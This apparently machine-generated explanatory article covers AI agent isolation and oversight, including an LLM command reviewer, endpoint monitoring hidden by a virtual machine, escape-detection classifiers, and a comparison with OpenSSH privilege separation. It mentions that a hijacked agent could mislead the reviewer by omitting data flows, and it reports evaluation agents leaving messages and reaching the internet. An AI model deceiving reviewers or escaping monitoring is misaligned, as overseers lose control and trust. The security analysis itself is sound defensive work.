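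The benchmark doesn't show how well the review protects against attacks, because the tasks contained none. When the reviewer rejected a command, the agent could defend it in a second round, and the reviewer accepted about nine in ten of these defences. On harmless tasks, this probably means the reviewer was too suspicious at first. But a hijacked agent would also write a defence, and it could leave out where an address came from or what private data a command would send. *L3M* therefore treats review as an additional layer and relies on its tokens to enforce the boundary.

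### What security software can no longer see

Stronger isolation can also make an agent harder to monitor. Many companies run endpoint detection software, which checks employees' computers for signs of an attack. When Anthropic offered Cowork to such companies, their security teams asked why this software couldn't monitor activity inside it. Anthropic explains that the virtual machine that confines Claude also blocks the software, so it appears as one opaque process. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. Cowork sessions now run in the cloud by default, so the work doesn't happen on the monitored computer.

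The summer's incidents show why a delay matters. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions itself. OpenAI, by contrast, says an internal team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know how significant the messages were.

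A harness can recover some visibility by monitoring the model's tool calls. During its evaluations, Anthropic now runs a classifier that checks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This doesn't require security software inside the virtual machine, but it may miss what a program does after it starts.

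### Why the separation cost OpenSSH so little

Privilege separation slowed OpenSSH logins by less than the measurement error. Provos and colleagues kept all of the server's functions by moving privileged operations to the monitor instead of removing them. They could do this because they knew which operations a login needs, so the monitor can check each request with ordinary code.

L3M's restricted configuration removes operations. It has no general substitute for the shell, because nobody knows in advance which commands a new task will need. The checks on the remaining tools seem to add little overhead, since successful attempts with restricted tools used about as many tokens as those with a shell and took slightly less time. The losses come from work the restricted tools can't do. When L3M keeps the shell, a model judges commands instead, and the median review of one command takes more than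 ten times as long as a complete login did in 2003.

An agent with a narrow job can come much closer to OpenSSH's result. Jacob and colleagues found this for online shopping and scheduling meetings, but not for fixing bugs.
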